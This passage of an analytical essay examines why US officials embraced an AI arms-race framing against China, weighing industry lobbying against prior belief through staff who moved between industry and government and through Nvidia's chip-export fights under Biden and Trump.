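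This account is persuasive about early 2025 but not about the years before. The officials who spoke to Axios had been prioritizing China well before the election, and senators were talking about AI in nationalist terms in 2023. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, so at least one critique had had six years to take effect. The debate also continued after R1. In June 2026, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* collected essays against the framing. In announcing it, the school wrote that the idea of an arms race "has taken hold of contemporary geopolitics", so the idea was still established eighteen months after R1.

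### Telling the explanations apart

The hardest question is whether officials supported the race because companies persuaded them or because they already believed in it. The two explanations are difficult to separate, partly because the same people worked in both industry and government. Eric Schmidt ran Google before chairing the congressional commission that warned about China in 2021. In Trump's White House, Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Helberg advises Palantir's chief executive, though it was Kuiken who proposed the AGI programme to the USCC.

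Chip exports are a partial test of whether corporate interests or officials' beliefs mattered more. Nvidia, a powerful company, wanted to sell chips to China, but Biden's officials restricted the sales because they conflicted with the administration's beliefs. Under Trump, Nvidia wanted much the same thing and got more of it from officials such as David Sacks, who already thought that Chinese AI should run on American chips. This suggests that lobbying works best when officials are already inclined to agree. The comparison doesn't show where those views came from, and Sacks's years as a technology investor may have had a lot to do with his.

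The election and the release of R1 may have prevented the critiques from catching on later, but they can't have caused Washington to adopt a view it held before either event. Obscurity is a reasonable explanation for why the forum posts changed so little, but a poor one for Ding's work.

The effect of those divisions is much harder to judge, because we can't observe a 2024 in which the safety movement was united or the critics all agreed about AGI. If congressional aides said they had dismissed the critics because the experts couldn't agree, that would be good evidence that the divisions mattered. The USCC's drafts and correspondence from 2024 would be even more useful, because they might show whether anyone objected to the AGI programme before all twelve members voted for it, and how Kuiken replied.
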